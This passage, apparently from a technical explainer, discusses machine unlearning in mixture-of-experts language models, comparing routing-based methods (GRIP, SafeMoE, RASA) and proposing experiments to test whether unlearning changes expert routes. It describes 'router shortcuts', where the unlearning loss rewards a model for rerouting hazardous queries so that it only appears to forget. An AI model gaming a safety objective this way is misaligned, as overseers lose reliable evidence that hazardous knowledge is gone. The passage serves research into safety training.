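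Researchers could test the assumption in a small model by training it twice from the same starting point, once with the forget set and once without. The starting point must be the same because experts have no fixed order, so expert 5 in one model might otherwise correspond to expert 12 in the other. Comparing routes on retained inputs would show how much the forget set had influenced them. A third run, with a different, randomly chosen set of data removed, would show how much routes vary anyway.

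To measure privacy leakage on MUSE, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the same base model on only the retain data. Comparing its routes with those of the model before unlearning could provide a partial answer, but they don't report this comparison. If it gave an RS of around 0.8, for example, GRIP's values of 0.94 and above would mean that GRIP changes routes less than leaving out the forget data would.

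SafeMoE uses the original routes as its target, which is a poor choice for safety training wherever those routes lead to harmful answers. RASA avoids this problem by copying the routes of refused prompts.

Developers might also try to make shortcuts less likely before unlearning begins. A training loss presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, ties routers more closely to their experts during pretraining, but its effect on router shortcuts appears to be untested. Closer coupling might make harmful rerouting easier to notice, because the model would perform worse on tokens sent to the wrong expert. But the unlearning loss rewards poor performance on hazardous questions, so closer coupling could also make the shortcut more likely.
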